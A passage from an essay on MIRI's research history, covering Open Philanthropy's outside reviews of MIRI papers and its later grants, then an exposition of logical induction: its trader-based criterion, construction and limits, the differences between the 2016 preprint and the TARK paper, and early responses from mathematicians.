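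This is the clearest case in the exchange of an outside reader improving a MIRI paper. The preprint had been public since April 2016, but the corrections came after a review by someone who knew the field and had agreed to examine the proofs. A conference referee might have found the same errors, but might not have read that far if working to a deadline.

#### Missed literature and a standard method

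The same reviewer listed much earlier research on delayed feedback. The authors had missed a 2015 paper by Kent Quanrud and Daniel Khashabi and had misdescribed a 2013 paper by Pooria Joulani, András György and Csaba Szepesvári as requiring bounded delays. According to the reviewer, the 2013 results also cover delays that grow without limit, provided they grow slowly enough. The current preprint cites both papers and credits the 2013 one with much better bounds when the expected delay is finite. The other outside reviewer, however, knew of no other work on unbounded delays and considered the setting quite new.

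The reviewer who knew the literature also asked why the authors had not used the exponentially weighted average forecaster. This standard method averages the forecasters' predictions, giving each forecaster a weight that shrinks exponentially as its losses accumulate. Soares answered with the coin example, which the authors had designed partly to defeat this method. After a long run of heads, nearly all the weight goes to the forecaster that predicts heads, and the method confidently predicts heads for a toss that is really 50–50. Reducing the influence of older losses does not help, because the latest run is so long that it outweighs all the earlier tosses.

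Soares's counterexample shows that the method the reviewer suggested fails as stated. But the reviewer had also said that if the method failed, the paper should explain why. The paper discussed the version with fading weights, and Soares had to point out that the plain version fails on the same example. In ordinary peer review, the author could have said this in a reply and added a sentence to the paper. A supervisor in learning theory would probably have asked for that sentence before submission.

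The other outside reviewer questioned the example itself. Researchers often define regret as an expected value, an average over all the ways the coins might land. The reviewer argued that the even-odds forecaster performs well on that definition, even though one unlucky sequence of tosses can leave it far behind. The example would then give no reason to abandon the standard measure. Soares did not reply to this point separately, but he said he agreed with "pretty much all" of the review.

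#### How hard was the result?

Open Philanthropy asked the outside reviewers how long someone else would need to get similar results. The reviewer who had checked Lemma 7 thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher with the right background could reproduce the ideas in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write them up correctly. The other reviewer thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two.

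The lower estimate seems too low. The reviewer who gave it said the paper proved only that the algorithm finishes in finite time, which is easy to prove. But the main theorem is that the algorithm's performance approaches the optimum, as the same reviewer had stated earlier in the review. The other reviewer had worked through the details and found mistakes in them. Both reviewers also made their estimates after reading the solution, so they already had the choice of problem and the idea of spacing out the comparisons. Even so, a month or two of work by one expert is modest for a paper with three authors, and Soares himself called the algorithm "pretty easy to come up with".

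### Soares's forecasts and the results

Before the reviewers began, Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's investigation, asked Soares to predict their verdicts. Soares gave probabilities for "good", "meh" and "bad" responses from the outside reviewers, and warned that he had not thought very hard about the probabilities.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
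| Reflection in a theorem prover | 10% | 65% | 25% | One outside review, strongly favourable |
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two outside reviews, both unimpressed by its significance |
| Unbounded delays | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two outside reviews, both largely negative |
| Optimal predictors (unpublished draft) | 25% | 35% | 40% | "Very mixed", counting the advisers' reviews |

Soares was right to expect little enthusiasm for the two papers on logical uncertainty. He had predicted that most readers would find *Inductive Coherence* well written and correct but not understand the problem or its applications, and this is close to what happened. He also foresaw complaints that the delays paper ignored standard simplifications from online learning. He expected the reviews to resemble some from IJCAI, a major AI conference, and to be no better than the peer reviews he had already forwarded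 to Open Philanthropy. MIRI had therefore already met this reaction from ordinary referees.

Soares's prediction was least accurate for the paper that outsiders liked most. He thought that many readers would fail to understand the theorem-proving work or would dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel's theorems, so he gave it only a 10% chance of a good review. The favourable review suggests that he underestimated how well specialists would respond to work in their own field, though one review cannot show that the 10% figure was wrong. He gave at least a 40% chance of a good review to another MIRI paper, on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, which Open Philanthropy did not review. His own list of five had room for that paper because he had counted the two logical uncertainty papers as a single result.

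Soares wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the delays result incorrect, apart from typographical errors, or if reviewers found serious technical flaws in any of the papers. Nobody called the delays theorem false, but a reviewer found faults that left its proof incomplete. Soares's confidence in the written proof was therefore unjustified, though he may have been right about the theorem. A good referee is especially useful in such cases.

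### What the reviews could and could not judge

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and most of the criticisms as reasonable. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, with less confidence, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. MIRI did not accept either conclusion.

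Much of the disagreement was about AI rather than the papers. The advisers largely agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Soares agreed that advanced systems would rely on heuristics, but he argued that a heuristic that approximates a failing method will probably not work well either. He thought he and the advisers differed mainly on how hard it is to make a powerful system safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and on whether basic research can change which kind of system arrives first. A referee can check a theorem about delayed feedback without having an opinion on either question. In *MIRI update and fundraising case*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, MIRI also called itself relatively pessimistic about making advanced AI safe without new and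 more principled paradigms.

Soares also defended MIRI's choice of problems. One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence*, who had looked briefly at two or three other MIRI papers, wrote that the authors were "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares replied that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that established methods did not suit. He said some deep problems might be fairly easy but still unsolved, because they fell between subfields and nobody had tried them. Such problems were often "an awkward fit for academia", which he said was part of the reason for having a nonprofit work on them.

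The reviews partly support Soares. Open Philanthropy struggled to find a second person qualified to judge the theorem-proving paper, and its reviewer thought universities were neglecting the skills it required. The specialists in online learning wanted more realistic assumptions and efficient algorithms in the delays paper, but Soares thought most of the usual simplifications would have destroyed its connection with the problem he cared about. MIRI's work could still be published despite the awkward fit. The theorem-proving paper had already appeared at a refereed conference, as had some of the other examples Soares gave of success with unusual tools. Many of the reviewers' complaints were about notation, citations, examples and proofs, which MIRI could have improved without changing the problem. Soares admitted as much about the notation in the delays paper, saying "we aren't natives to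 this subfield."

Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected in advance to judging the work by its difficulty. In an email that Soares published with his replies, he predicted that the most useful ideas in AI safety would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would read the three-paragraph explanation and think, "Oh I could have thought of that." His example was causal models, whose basic idea is much simpler than the mathematics that Judea Pearl later proved about them. Yudkowsky took a hard-looking MIRI result as a sign that the researchers were still confused.

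If Yudkowsky was right, asking how long a graduate student would need was a poor way to measure the value of the research. His view would also explain why he and the outside reviewers might rank the same papers in opposite orders, since the theorem-proving paper was well received partly because it required rare skills. But unimportant ideas also look simple afterwards, so his argument shows only that an easy result may be valuable. Further evidence is needed to show that a particular one is. The argument also offers little support for the delays paper, whose central idea was simple but whose proof was long enough to contain several mistakes.

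MIRI cited later work as evidence that the two papers were valuable. Soares agreed that neither was particularly compelling alone, but he was interested in how the obvious method for respecting logical relations seemed incompatible with the obvious method for learning frequencies. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, which does both and which Garrabrant and colleagues released as a preprint in September 2016. An adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* had also thought the tension between the methods might be more interesting than the paper itself. The outside reviewers had a harder task because each form covered one paper and neither paper contained the later result. A researcher who submits such intermediate steps separately to a journal or conference will face the same problem.

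According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much longer conversations than they had time for. If so, unfavourable reviews would be weak evidence about the quality of the work. The theorem-proving review counts against that prediction, because the reviewer understood and admired the paper without any such conversation. The prediction is more plausible for the logical uncertainty papers, where the reviewers mainly complained that they could not see the point.

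The delays paper partly supports the advisers' comparison of MIRI's output to one to three years' work by an unsupervised graduate student. An experienced supervisor in learning theory would probably have caught the omitted references, unfamiliar notation and faulty lemma, but could also have changed the research. One adviser said good work on faulty reasoning would look more like double Q-learning, a method that corrects overoptimism in systems trained by trial and error. A student who took that advice might have written a better-received paper and never arrived at logical induction. Soares thought research like double Q-learning was worthwhile and that the existing machine learning community was well placed to do it.

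The title page of *Inductive Coherence* lists university affiliations alongside MIRI for two of its four authors, UCLA for Garrabrant and the University of Southern California for Demski. It does not indicate whether anyone at either university supervised the work. Despite these affiliations, the paper drew complaints about its motivation and missing literature.

### The grants of 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite the reviews. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, but it thought one could argue for any annual amount from nothing to $1.5 million. The grant was similar to what it expected to give stronger academic researchers in the field, though it did not mean to imply that MIRI's research alone was as valuable as theirs.

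Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had written about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when few others did, and had helped other researchers and organizations get started. Open Philanthropy expected the grant to increase the number and variety of people working on AI safety. It hoped that MIRI's new research on machine learning might go better, and it wanted to compensate senior staff for their time on the review. It was also uncertain of its own assessment, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Its reservations included MIRI's undiplomatic communication, its limited engagement with mainstream academia and its lack of practical experience in machine learning, with Taylor as the one exception.

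At the time, Open Philanthropy planned a fuller reassessment after two years and said it would then probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research, or some other new achievement. It increased its support sooner, in 2017, when it recommended $3.75 million over three years. The $1.25 million a year was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

One very positive review of logical induction strongly influenced Open Philanthropy's decision to make the grant. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described them as a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field. It had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It said it would not normally make such a grant to a laboratory on the strength of one review, but that this review mattered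 because of MIRI's history, values and unusual perspective. It had also made more AI safety grants since 2016, so it was less worried that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI.

Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research, on balance, after hearing its technical advisers' views, but it had become more confident that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A favourable opinion from one respected machine learning researcher thus helped MIRI to obtain two and a half times as much money a year, before any journal or conference had published the long proofs behind logical induction. MIRI needed that researcher's attention, but got it without moving any of its theorists to a university.

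## Logical induction: the theorem, the long preprint and the conference paper

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Five MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, presented it in a long preprint in September 2016. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant et al., 2017) is a much shorter account, presented at TARK, a refereed conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. Both versions state the same criterion and main theorem, but the construction and full proofs are in the preprint.

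### Beliefs as market prices

The method treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each sentence φ in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. A price of 0.75 means the reasoner considers φ 75% likely.

Meanwhile, a theorem prover works through the consequences of some fixed axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues represent it as a "deductive process", a computable sequence of finite sets D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, where Dₙ contains the theorems proved by day n. For example, Dₙ could be the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, that have a proof of at most n characters. The prover is reliable but slow, so the reasoner must set sensible prices for sentences long before the prover settles them.

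The reasoner's opponents are traders. A trader's strategy for each day is a formula that turns the prices up to and including that day into orders to buy and sell. For example, a trader might buy three shares of one sentence at 40 cents and sell two of another at 30 cents, for a net cost of 60 cents. A trader is "efficiently computable" if some program can write out its strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in n. A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price crosses a threshold.

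A trader may hold shares in sentences that the prover has not settled, so the value of its holdings is uncertain. The definition therefore uses every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems proved so far, given the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each of these plausible worlds gives a value for the trader's cash and shares. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit, which means it risks a finite amount for unlimited possible gains.

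Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the prover proves the sentence on day 10. After day 9, the trader is down $4.50 in the worst plausible world. From day 10, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is $5 ahead that day and $50 ahead on day 100. Its losses never exceed $4.50, while its gains grow without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, spending $5. Once the prover reaches "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices stay the same, the trader can keep repeating the trade.

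A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it relative to a given deductive process. The polynomial-time limit is partly for mathematical convenience. A narrower class of traders would give a less capable inductor that runs faster.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the criterion as a weaker form of an old condition in the philosophy of probability, immunity to Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and others defended the laws of probability by arguing that a reasoner who breaks them is vulnerable to one. But a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can set up a Dutch book, so a reasoner who is immune to them all must be logically omniscient. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had called for a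 weaker condition. The new criterion considers only bookmakers with limited computing time, and it lets them win a limited amount.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The preprint proves this by constructing one.

The first difficulty is listing the efficient traders, since no program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. The algorithm instead lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n it runs each program it considers for the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, that trader does nothing for the day. The list therefore contains every efficient trader and no inefficient ones.

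Some of these traders would run up unlimited losses, which could cancel out another's gains. The algorithm therefore makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy with a budget of $b scales down its orders whenever they might take its losses past $b in a plausible world, and it stops trading if it has already lost that much. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so one of its copies has a large enough budget to make exactly the same trades as the original.

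Next the algorithm adds all the copies into one trader. The copy of trader k with budget $b gets a weight of 2^−(k+b), so trader 3 with a budget of $4 is scaled to 1/128 of its original size. With these weights the copies can never lose more than $2 in total. If one copy has unlimited gains, its weighted gains are also unlimited, and the other copies' losses are too small to cancel them. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the combined trader does too, and the algorithm only has to defeat that one trader. Trader k joins on day k, which keeps each day's calculation finite.

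On day n, the algorithm receives the combined trader's strategy before it sets prices. It then looks for prices at which that strategy would gain at most 2^−n dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. These daily limits of half a dollar, a quarter, an eighth and so on never add up to more than $1, so the combined trader cannot make unlimited gains. No efficient trader can exploit the market either.

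To show that such prices exist, the preprint uses a rule that raises the trial price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy at the trial prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, but the rule is continuous and always produces valid prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one set of prices stays the same under it. At those prices, the trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, and it cannot profit from any of these. The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one that is close enough.

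Suppose a market has one sentence and a trader that demands 0.6 − p shares at price p. The trader buys 0.2 shares at a price of 0.4 and sells 0.3 at 0.9. The rule turns any trial price p into p + (0.6 − p), which is 0.6, so 0.6 is the only price it leaves unchanged. The trader makes no trade at that price. If the trader instead demands 1.5 − p shares, it buys at every price, and the rule raises the price to 1. The trader then pays 50 cents for half a share, which can never be worth more than that.

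The argument fails for traders that can change their orders abruptly. Since the market is a program, arithmetic can express the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". Suppose a trader buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one at any other price. The rule then moves every price below 50 cents up to $1 and every other price down to $0, so no price stays the same. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

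### A trader in the digits of π

The same definitions explain why a logical inductor gives a probability of about 10% to a remote digit of π being a 7. Let φₙ be the sentence "digit number f(n) of π is a 7", where f grows extremely fast. It has to, because an efficient trader would have time to calculate the nth digit by day n. The preprint uses the Ackermann function, which soon produces numbers far too large to write out.

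Suppose that the price of φₙ on day n is below 9 cents on infinitely many days. A trader can buy one share on such a day, wait until the prover has settled that digit, and then buy another, so it never has more than one unsettled share. If a tenth of the digits it bets on are 7s, a thousand shares cost less than $90 and pay about $100, and the profit keeps growing as the trader buys more. This trader exploits the market, which the criterion forbids, so the price can be below 9 cents on only finitely many days.

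The same argument works for any price below 10 cents, such as 9.9 cents. A trader that sells overpriced shares keeps the price from staying above 10 cents, so Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1/10. In the full proof, the trader buys larger fractions of a share as the price falls, so that its orders vary continuously with the price. It waits for results for the same reason that the algorithm in MIRI's earlier paper on unbounded delays does.

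The argument assumes that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a set of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. This is plausible for π, but mathematicians have not even proved that 7s make up a tenth of its digits overall. If such a method existed, some trader would use it, and the prices would come to reflect its better predictions.

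### What follows from the criterion

The preprint derives many other properties from the criterion. It proves some by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the property, and deduces others from results already proved.

The price of every sentence converges to a limit, P∞(φ). If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at the bottom and sell at the top forever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute. Sentences that the axioms leave open get a limit strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25 cents, another for 12.5 cents and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but it would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in any plausible world where the sentence is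 true.

Garrabrant and colleagues also link logical induction to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that predicts sequences of data by weighing every computable explanation, and which no program can carry out exactly. If the language has extra symbols that the axioms do not constrain, the limiting prices predict a sequence of values for them at least as well as Solomonoff's method, up to a constant factor. The inductor can therefore learn from observations as well as from proofs.

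**Timely belief in provable patterns.** As with inductive coherence, if an efficient program can list theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long their proofs are. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though the axioms cannot prove this as a general rule. Running the program on input n proves it for that input, but the run might not finish until long after day n. For large enough n, the inductor is confident by day n that the output will be one of the three. It also learns to give the three outputs probabilities that add up to about 1, even when it can't tell which is correct.

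Together with the result on digits of π, this means a logical inductor has both abilities that MIRI's two earlier papers had achieved only separately.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. The calibration theorem for logical inductors applies to any efficiently listed sequence of sentences that the axioms can prove or disprove. Suppose Pₙ(φₙ), the probability the inductor gives the nth sentence on day n, is between a and b infinitely often. If the proportion of those sentences that are true approaches a limit, that limit is also between a and b, apart from a technical allowance for probabilities very close to a or b.

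The proportion may not approach a limit. In the preprint's example, which resembles the coin tosses in the delays paper, sentences come in ever longer blocks, and a remote digit of π determines whether a whole block is true or false. A reasoner that rightly gives each sentence a 50% probability will appear to have a terrible record after a block of a billion true sentences. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning arbitrarily close to the range from a to b. If an efficient program can find out how each prediction turned out before the inductor has to make the next one, there is a stronger guarantee that the average error tends to zero.

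**Self-trust.** Let f(n) be some day after day n. A logical inductor's probability for φₙ on day n approaches the probability it expects to give φₙ on day f(n). It therefore doesn't persistently give a low probability to a kind of claim while expecting to give it a high one the next day. It also learns to treat its future probabilities as evidence. Its probability for φₙ, conditional on later giving φₙ more than 95%, is at least 95%, minus an error that vanishes as n grows. This conditional form requires the inductor to give the condition a non-negligible probability.

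The formal theorem replaces the sharp 95% threshold with a gradual one, because a sharp version would be false. Let φₙ be the sentence "on day f(n) the inductor will assign this sentence a probability below 50%". If that later probability is exactly 50%, φₙ is false, so the inductor's current probability for φₙ, conditional on that exact value, should be close to zero. If the condition is only that the later probability will be extremely close to 50%, the inductor can't predict whether it will be below 50%, and its conditional probability for φₙ is about 50%.

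Self-trust makes logical induction relevant to the Löbian obstacle, under which a reliable program cannot prove that everything a successor proves is true. Löb's theorem is about proofs, and a logical inductor has high confidence in its later beliefs without proving them correct. It treats the consistency of its axioms similarly. Kurt Gödel had shown that axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. But for any computable function g, however fast it grows, an inductor over consistent axioms becomes nearly certain by day n that they yield no contradiction in a proof of g(n) symbols or fewer. The probability it assigns to their never yielding a contradiction stays strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit.

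The result about trust covers only an inductor's trust in later stages of the same algorithm, though. Analyzing a program that decides whether to build a successor of a different design would require further results, including a theory of how to decide.

### Limits of the result

"Timely" has a weak meaning in these theorems. When Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, the inductor eventually assigns each φₙ a probability close to 1 by day n, but the theorem does not specify when this begins. It could take longer than the age of the universe. An outside reviewer had made much the same complaint about *Inductive Coherence* a few months earlier.

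Better analysis cannot fully remove this weakness. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and every margin of error, a day by which the sentence's price must be within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching its price. The search will find a proof if there is one. If there isn't, the price converges to something below 1, so for some small margin it will be too low after the deadline, and we will know the sentence is not a theorem. But no program can decide this for every sentence of arithmetic, so no program can calculate the deadlines. This rules out a single rule for all theorems, but leaves open whether useful bounds exist for narrower classes and how much extra computing time could speed up learning.

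The criterion also doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. If someone set every price to zero on day 23 and restored the algorithm the next day, the market would still be a logical inductor. Even without interference, its early probabilities can be incoherent. On day 17, for example, it might assign 12% to "φ and ψ" but only 1% to ψ alone.

The algorithm is much too slow to use. For each list of prices it tries, it checks every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false, and 40 sentences can be labelled in about a trillion ways. The preprint does not give an overall running time, because that depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. Garrabrant and his co-authors did not mean the algorithm as a practical tool. They compared it with Solomonoff induction, which is even less practical but has helped researchers think about methods that combine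 many predictors.

A logical inductor also fails one traditional test of inductive reasoning. The philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who sees more and more, and eventually all, of the instances of a general law should become certain of the law. No computable method can do this while also becoming fully consistent in the limit. For example, a logical inductor comes to believe every particular case of the claim that the axioms are consistent, but never becomes certain of the general claim.

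Finally, the theory covers belief but not decisions. The algorithm cannot direct its effort towards the questions that matter for a choice, as a person usually would. It also does not settle how an agent should reason about what would have happened if its own program had produced a different output, which was one of the central problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda. The preprint discusses such questions but describes the method's performance on them as unclear.

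### From the preprint to the conference paper

The main differences between the two versions are in what they leave out and which earlier work they discuss.

| | Preprint, 2016 | Conference paper, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than 100 pages | About 15 pages |
| Title | The name of the method | The name of the problem |
| Requirements for good reasoning | 17, of which the method clearly meets 12 | The same 12 |
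| Epistemic logic | Named in a list of fields it does not cover | A paragraph of comparison |
| Algorithm | Constructed in full | Existence stated |
| Proofs | Complete | A few sketches, with references to the preprint |

The new title uses a phrase familiar to TARK's audience. Specialists in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, have long regarded logical omniscience as a defect of their standard models. Garrabrant and colleagues explain to these readers how their approach differs from models of how a limited reasoner changes its mind, which usually add special symbols for "knows" or "believes". Logical induction needs no such symbols, because the inductor is a program and ordinary arithmetic can describe what programs do. It avoids the usual paradoxes of self-reference by expressing beliefs as probabilities.

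They also admit a weakness in that comparison. A logical inductor's belief updates are "not very transparent", since each price comes from a search for a fixed point among a huge number of traders. They suggest that someone might find a more principled account of how a single new proof should change a reasoner's probabilities. The paragraph could be a response to a referee or just an adjustment for a new audience. Either way, writing for specialists led the researchers to compare their work with a field that the preprint had mentioned only in passing.

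The conference paper's shorter list of requirements makes the result look more complete than it is. In the preprint, Garrabrant and his co-authors listed 17 properties that other writers had wanted from a good reasoner and said which ones their method lacked. It fails Gaifman's test, is inefficient, and does not direct its reasoning towards decisions. It is unclear whether the method can reason well about impossible suppositions or give a new theory credit for explaining evidence that was already known. The conference paper's list omits all five properties, so the method satisfies everything on it. The authors do call their proposal "a partial solution", and they had to cut something to fit so few pages, but the list of failures was short and would have helped a reader who had only the refereed version.

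Both versions say little about the dangers of advanced AI. The conference paper opens with mathematicians' uncertainty about unproved conjectures, using the example of Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on gaps between primes, which seemed to make the twin prime conjecture more likely without showing by how much. Neither the abstract nor the introduction mentions AI. In the preprint's closing discussion, the authors explain that they want to help scientists obtain guarantees about systems that reason about programs, themselves and their own effects on the world. They argue that practical systems will rely on approximations, and that engineers will find these easier to make reliable if they can relate them to an ideal method known to behave well. They also suggest uses in economics and game theory, where models often assume perfect reasoners.

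MIRI's researchers were therefore able to present the work to an academic audience without relying on their views about AI risk. They also did not have to change the criterion or the theorem, which are the same in both versions. This counts against the worry that academic publication forces theorists to replace their problems with more familiar ones. But this was an easy case, because logicians and philosophers had already studied the problem for decades.

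### The journal submission

In October 2016 a reader asked whether the result would appear in a journal or at a conference. A MIRI staff member replied that the authors were submitting it to journals and that MIRI would announce any change in its publication status. He thought logical induction was useful both as research and as a way to start collaborations with academics. He did not expect all of MIRI's work to be useful in both ways. He said it would make no sense for a nonprofit to recreate academia's pressure to publish, and that MIRI would be better off at a university if it wanted that pressure.

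No journal version appears to exist. The authors posted a fifth version of the preprint in December 2020. It is unclear whether a journal rejected the paper or the authors gave up. A paper this long is a lot of work for referees, and revising it for them would have taken the authors a good deal of time. By late 2018 Soares was no longer putting much effort into writing papers, and MIRI had turned to research it kept private.

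TARK's acceptance therefore does not establish that referees checked the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues state the main theorem without proof and refer readers to the preprint for the construction and technical details. A conference referee could judge whether the problem was interesting, the definitions made sense and the claims were plausible. A referee might also have read the preprint, but would not normally have had to check a hundred pages of supporting material. The outside reviewer who found gaps in the proof of the delays paper had the whole proof in the paper under review. There is no public record of a referee examining the much longer proofs behind logical induction in the same way.

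The conference paper passed peer review with MIRI as the only affiliation listed for all five authors. They included Critch, who dates his CHAI post from 2017, and Benson-Tilsen, who had a doctoral place at Berkeley. The theorem and its proofs had been public since the previous September, so a post that began in 2017 could have affected only the short conference version.

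## Published responses to logical induction

Mathematicians and computer scientists commented favorably on logical induction within weeks of its release in September 2016. Work that builds on it is harder to find. The main example is a 2023 theory of choice by MIRI's Abram Demski and two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University. Several philosophers proposed solutions to the same problem around 2020, but they were mainly developing older ideas from their own field. Open Philanthropy's enthusiastic 2017 reviewer was anonymous, so the public responses are better evidence of who was interested in the result and what they thought of it.

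### Mathematicians on analogy and old evidence

In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) explained the preprint to readers of the n-Category Café, a group blog about mathematics, physics and philosophy. Mathematicians already give rough probabilities to statements they cannot settle. For example, a large number N that nobody has tried to divide has about a 1 in ln N chance of being prime, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

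Yuan then showed why ordinary probability theory cannot account for such estimates. By a theorem he attributed to Haim Gaifman, a reasoner with coherent probabilities can be uncertain only about which model of its axioms is right. A model is a mathematical structure in which all the axioms hold. The axioms of arithmetic have many models besides the ordinary whole numbers, and some statements are true in some models and false in others. But theorems are true in every model, so a coherent reasoner must be certain of all of them and is still logically omniscient.

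Yuan hoped, "very speculatively", that logical induction might help to explain the informal probabilistic arguments that mathematicians use. His example was Kent Boklan and John Conway's argument that the five known Fermat primes, which are primes of the form 2^(2^n) + 1, are probably the only ones. Numbers of this form grow so quickly that the chances of each later one being prime add up to very little.

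The philosopher David Corfield, who had written a book chapter on degrees of belief in mathematics, was less satisfied. Garrabrant and colleagues had acknowledged that their algorithm could not direct its effort towards particular questions. Corfield inferred that the algorithm would explain very little about what gives a mathematician a reasoned belief in a conjecture, which he considered one of the most interesting parts of the subject. Following the mathematician George Pólya, he thought that much of this belief came from analogy.

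One of Pólya's examples was Leonhard Euler's calculation of the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …. Euler noticed that sin x / x is zero at ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. He factored it as if it were an ordinary polynomial with those roots:

sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives x² a coefficient of −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). In the usual series for sin x / x, that coefficient is −1/6, so the sum must be π²/6. Euler had no theorem that allowed him to treat an infinite series like a polynomial. Karl Weierstrass supplied one in the following century. Corfield wanted to know why Euler's trust in the resemblance was reasonable before then.

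The mathematician Mike Shulman asked whether a logical inductor could detect analogies. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the preprint, replied that in a certain sense it could. Suppose an efficient program can list two sequences of statements, φ₁, φ₂, … about one kind of object and ψ₁, ψ₂, … about another. If the statements are hard to settle but φₙ and ψₙ usually have the same truth value, the inductor's probabilities for them will approach each other, unless it finds a better way to predict φₙ.

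Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies matched statements one for one. Benson-Tilsen agreed and offered a more general argument. If mathematicians have some repeatable mental procedure for making good guesses, an efficient program could presumably carry it out. Some trader would bet according to that program, and the inductor's probabilities would have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses.

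This is a good answer to Shulman if the assumption about mathematicians is right, but it does not explain to Corfield what the procedure is or why it works. Yuan thought that how human mathematicians use analogy was probably a question for cognitive science, whereas the preprint was about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power should reason.

Corfield also raised the problem of old evidence. Scientists gain confidence in a theory T when they find that it explains some evidence e they already knew. But if e is already accepted, so that Pr(e) = 1, Bayes' theorem gives Pr(T | e) = Pr(T), and e cannot support T. His solution was to count the discovery that the theory explains the evidence as new evidence. Suppose you are 50% sure of a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off. A friend points out that at height zero it gives the correct area for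 a flat ring. You already knew the ring's area, but not that the formula gave it. If there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and would still pass this test, your confidence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

Yuan agreed that the puzzle came from assuming logical omniscience, because learning that a theory implies an old fact is learning something new about logic. The example therefore supports the preprint's choice of problem but not its proposed solution, since the preprint had left unclear how well logical inductors handle old evidence.

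Two well-known mathematicians suggested other approaches without assessing the preprint's method. Terence Tao mentioned a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak for a "Bayesian" version of complexity theory, but noted that it did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. John Baez recommended economists' research on bounded rationality, which takes into account the resources that reasoning uses. Soares replied that he was hopeful that logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality. He listed some open questions, including which results of game theory still hold for players with limited reasoning power, and asked Baez which directions he would like to see pursued, but the discussion ended there.

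### An objection from subjective probability

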